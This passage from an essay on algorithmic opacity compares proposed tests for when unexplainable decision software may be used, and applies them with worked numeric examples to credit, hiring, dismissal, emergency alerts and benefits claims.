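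The third is a health insurer whose software scores every claim. The insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold, and regularly checks some of them to make sure the software is still accurate. Employees decide the remaining claims without seeing the scores. The insurer tells them only that these are complicated cases that need human attention. They approve a sizeable share, and when they refuse a claim, they can give their own reasons.

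Each design still leaves something unexplained. The sepsis patient can learn what her tests showed, but perhaps not why nobody ordered a different test. Buijsman notes that the sepsis design also depends on doctors remaining able to choose tests themselves. In the screening programme, a healthy woman may have to undergo further tests because of an AI system whose findings can't be explained.

The insurer's employees don't see the scores, but they may realise that every claim they receive scored below the threshold, which could make them suspicious of the claims. The insurer could reduce this problem by also sending them some high-scoring claims. If 300 of every 1,000 claims scored low and the insurer added 100 that scored high, the software would have paid a quarter of the claims that employees reviewed.

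This arrangement works for insurance because paying one valid claim doesn't normally prevent the insurer from paying another. But giving one job applicant an interview can leave fewer for the others. Suppose an employer can interview 40 of 400 applicants. If software automatically selects 30, the other 370 compete for ten places, and their average chance falls from 10 percent to less than 3 percent. A person can explain how she chose the last ten, but the software has already filled most of the places.

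### Which way the errors fall

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, by the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, is mainly about organisations that choose to keep their systems secret. These organisations often say that people would game a system they understood, or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can be true, but point out that secrecy can also hide choices that benefit the organisation at the public's expense.

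They propose looking at a system's mistakes first, since an organisation can publish its error rates without helping anyone to game or copy the system. If the mistakes fall mostly in one direction, or the results differ strongly between social groups, this would create "rebuttable presumptions favoring further disclosure obligations", meaning that the organisation would have to justify the pattern or reveal more. It could disclose different information to applicants, the public and competitors, and release it in stages.

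The lender in the earlier example approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. Thirty of its borrowers defaulted, and its trial loans suggested that it had wrongly refused about 100 people. By that estimate, it wrongly refused more than three people for every borrower who defaulted. The lender could justify this ratio on the grounds that one default costs it as much as losing four good borrowers, so the 30 defaults cost it slightly more than the 100 refusals. But that calculation leaves out the harm to the applicants it wrongly refused. Cofone and Strandburg want to expose this kind of gap between private and public interests.

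Without the trial loans, a regulator would see the 30 defaults but none of the wrongful refusals, though it could still compare approval rates between groups. Even a clear pattern across 1,000 decisions can't show Ruth whether the lender made a mistake about her.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Deciding question | Consequence | Can an opaque model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes: House of Lords | Could the system substantially affect someone's life? | It must be able to explain its decisions | Perhaps, with a post-hoc explanation |
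| Stakes: Canada | How serious and lasting are the effects? | Stricter duties at higher levels, with a human decision at the top two | Yes, if the department meets those duties |
| Kind of decision: Robbins | Does this decision need reasons, whoever makes it? | No opaque model for that decision | Only where nobody needs reasons |
| Control of the rules: France | Can the algorithm revise its rules without approval? | It can't be the sole basis of an administrative decision | Only if the authority can still explain each decision |
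| Ability to contest: Freiesleben and colleagues | Can the organisation support a challenge? | If it can't, perhaps no automation | Yes |
| Role: Buijsman | Does the software supply the decision itself? | If it does, find another role for it | Yes, in a supporting role |
| Error pattern: Cofone and Strandburg | Do errors or results strongly favour one side or group? | The organisation must justify the pattern or disclose more | Yes |

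Babic and Cohen's criticism of current explanation methods applies most strongly to the House of Lords test, because that test depends on explanations being good enough to protect people. Rudin's proposed ban could supplement any of these tests, since it applies where an interpretable model performs equally well.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats making algorithms explicable as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. A hospital could then use an opaque model if that was the only way to save a life. But a company could also persuade itself that its reasons for secrecy were weighty enough, so someone outside the company would have to judge them.

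### Five cases

The next table applies the tests to an opaque model that doesn't change after training. In the first four cases, the model's output takes effect without human review, and in the last, it alerts an emergency operator. The entries for the French rule assume that a public body uses the model. Several entries are debatable because most of the proposals weren't written for all these cases.

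| Test | Spam filter | Credit refusal | CV screen | Dismissal | Emergency alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | Allowed | Only with an explanation | Depends how one counts the stakes | Only with an explanation | Only with an explanation |
| Robbins | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| France | Not covered | Only with a detailed explanation | Only with a detailed explanation | Only with a detailed explanation | Not covered, as an operator decides |
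| Freiesleben and colleagues | Allowed | Allowed if the lender supports challenges | Doubtful | Doubtful unless the employee can check the data | No time for a challenge |
| Buijsman | Allowed | Automate approvals only | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed as a second opinion |
| Cofone and Strandburg | Disclosure unlikely | Disclosure if errors are lopsided | Disclosure if groups fare differently | Disclosure if patterns emerge | Lopsided errors may be justified |

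**Spam filter.** None of the tests gives much reason to restrict an ordinary spam filter. If it hides a genuine message, the recipient can retrieve it from the spam folder. A filter that deleted messages without a trace would be more troubling, because someone might lose a job offer and never know.

In credit refusals, the disagreement is about what an applicant needs to get a mistake corrected. Ruth needs her file and a new decision, so Freiesleben and colleagues could accept an opaque model. Robbins could not, because he thinks refusing a loan requires reasons whether or not the file is correct. An applicant who lost points for changing jobs falls between the two positions. If the lender let her try different inputs, she could discover that the job change made the difference, but not why the lender counted it against her.

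Under Buijsman's approach, the software could approve 600 of the 1,000 applicants, saving the lender those reviews, and leave loan officers to decide the other 400. An officer reading Ruth's file would still see the false debt and might well refuse her. But the officer would have to give the debt as the reason, and Ruth could then send the receipt. Automating loan approvals is less safe than automating insurance payments, because a borrower who gets a loan she can't repay is also harmed.

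Robbins objects to the CV screen because nobody can verify who the best candidate is, and Buijsman's approach fails because interviews are scarce. An applicant who challenges her rejection can correct a record that omits her degree, but she can't easily show that she deserved to rank above people whose applications she has never seen. Only the House of Lords test leaves much room for doubt, since it depends on whether a substantial effect means one rejection or many.

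An employer without time to read 5,000 applications could apply a few published requirements and then choose at random among the people who met them, instead of using software to choose. Every applicant would understand why they had or hadn't got an interview. The employer would lose any ability the software had to identify the better applicants among those who qualified. But it may not know how large that loss is, because it can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed.

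**Dismissal.** Under all the tests, an organisation shouldn't act on an unexplained score alone, but the remedies differ. The Houston school district's formula was fixed, so the French ban on self-revising algorithms wouldn't have stopped it. The duty to explain each decision might have stopped it, and the demand for a workable way to challenge the scores would have. Buijsman's sepsis example suggests that software could be used more safely to point a manager to records worth examining, such as those of missing stock. The manager would then have to base any dismissal on what the records showed.

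**Emergency alert.** The House of Lords test gives its least attractive result in this case. If the accuracy figures Robbins reports are the shares of cardiac arrests recognised, operators would recognise 730 of every 1,000 and the software 930. A rule that delayed the software until its decisions could be explained would then leave up to 200 more people in every 1,000 without prompt help.

Robbins says that this software can't cause harm, because a patient it misses is no worse off than before. That is true only if operators keep listening as carefully as they did before. He raises the concern in a footnote that they may assume there is no cardiac arrest when the software gives no alert. If they relied on it completely, up to 70 people whom an operator would have helped could go unrecognised, though 270 others would be recognised only because of the software. The case for using it is still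 strong, but because more patients would be recognised overall, not because the software is harmless. An explanation would hardly help the operator during the call, whereas asking whether the patient is breathing takes a few seconds.

### When the alternative is a human decision

A common objection to all these restrictions, extending Zerilli and colleagues' point about double standards, is that people may be slower than software, biased, and no better at explaining their decisions. If so, banning opaque software may only replace one unexplained decision with another.

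Requiring a justification can lead to many more mistakes and long delays. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims. An opaque system would decide them in a day and get 8 percent wrong, while caseworkers would take ten weeks and get 12 percent wrong. If the office keeps the caseworkers, it makes 400 more mistakes and leaves people waiting for money they may need for rent. Appeals would have to correct a third of the caseworkers' mistakes to eliminate those extra errors, even if they corrected none of the system's.

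People who want restrictions can reply that the office might find an interpretable model that is about as accurate, or it could copy the insurer. If software immediately approved 6,000 straightforward claims, caseworkers would have only 4,000 to decide. Working at the same speed, they would finish in about four weeks instead of ten, and no claimant would lose a benefit because of an unexplained score.

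This reply addresses delay better than bias. The remaining 4,000 claimants are the ones most likely to be refused, and a prejudiced caseworker may give a respectable reason for each refusal. An opaque model could help here if the office used it as the Swedish screening programme did. A second caseworker could review any claim that the first refused but the model would have approved.

Suppose caseworkers refuse 1,500 claims, and the model would have approved 300 of them. The office could ask a second caseworker to review those 300 mixed with 300 other refusals, so that she couldn't tell which ones the model would have approved. She would have 600 files to review, and every refusal would still come from a person who could explain it. This would help less if she shared the first caseworkers' prejudices, or if the model had learned them from past decisions.

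*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also mentions a political concern, Henry Kissinger's worry that democratic decision-making is in trouble if it relies on a supposedly superior system that can't explain its decisions. Voters can question a minister about a policy and remove the government if they dislike the answer, but they have little recourse against a score that no minister understands. This may justify accepting somewhat slower or less accurate decisions from public bodies. The argument is much less persuasive for an emergency alert, where delay could kill someone, or for a private firm, whose managers voters can't remove.

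None of these replies justifies assuming that the human process works. An office that keeps its caseworkers can test them much as it would test software, such as by giving them invented claims that differ only in the claimant's name. It can also record how long decisions take and how often appeals succeed. If the caseworkers do badly and can't give better reasons than the software, the objection is right about that office, and claimants gain little from having a person decide.
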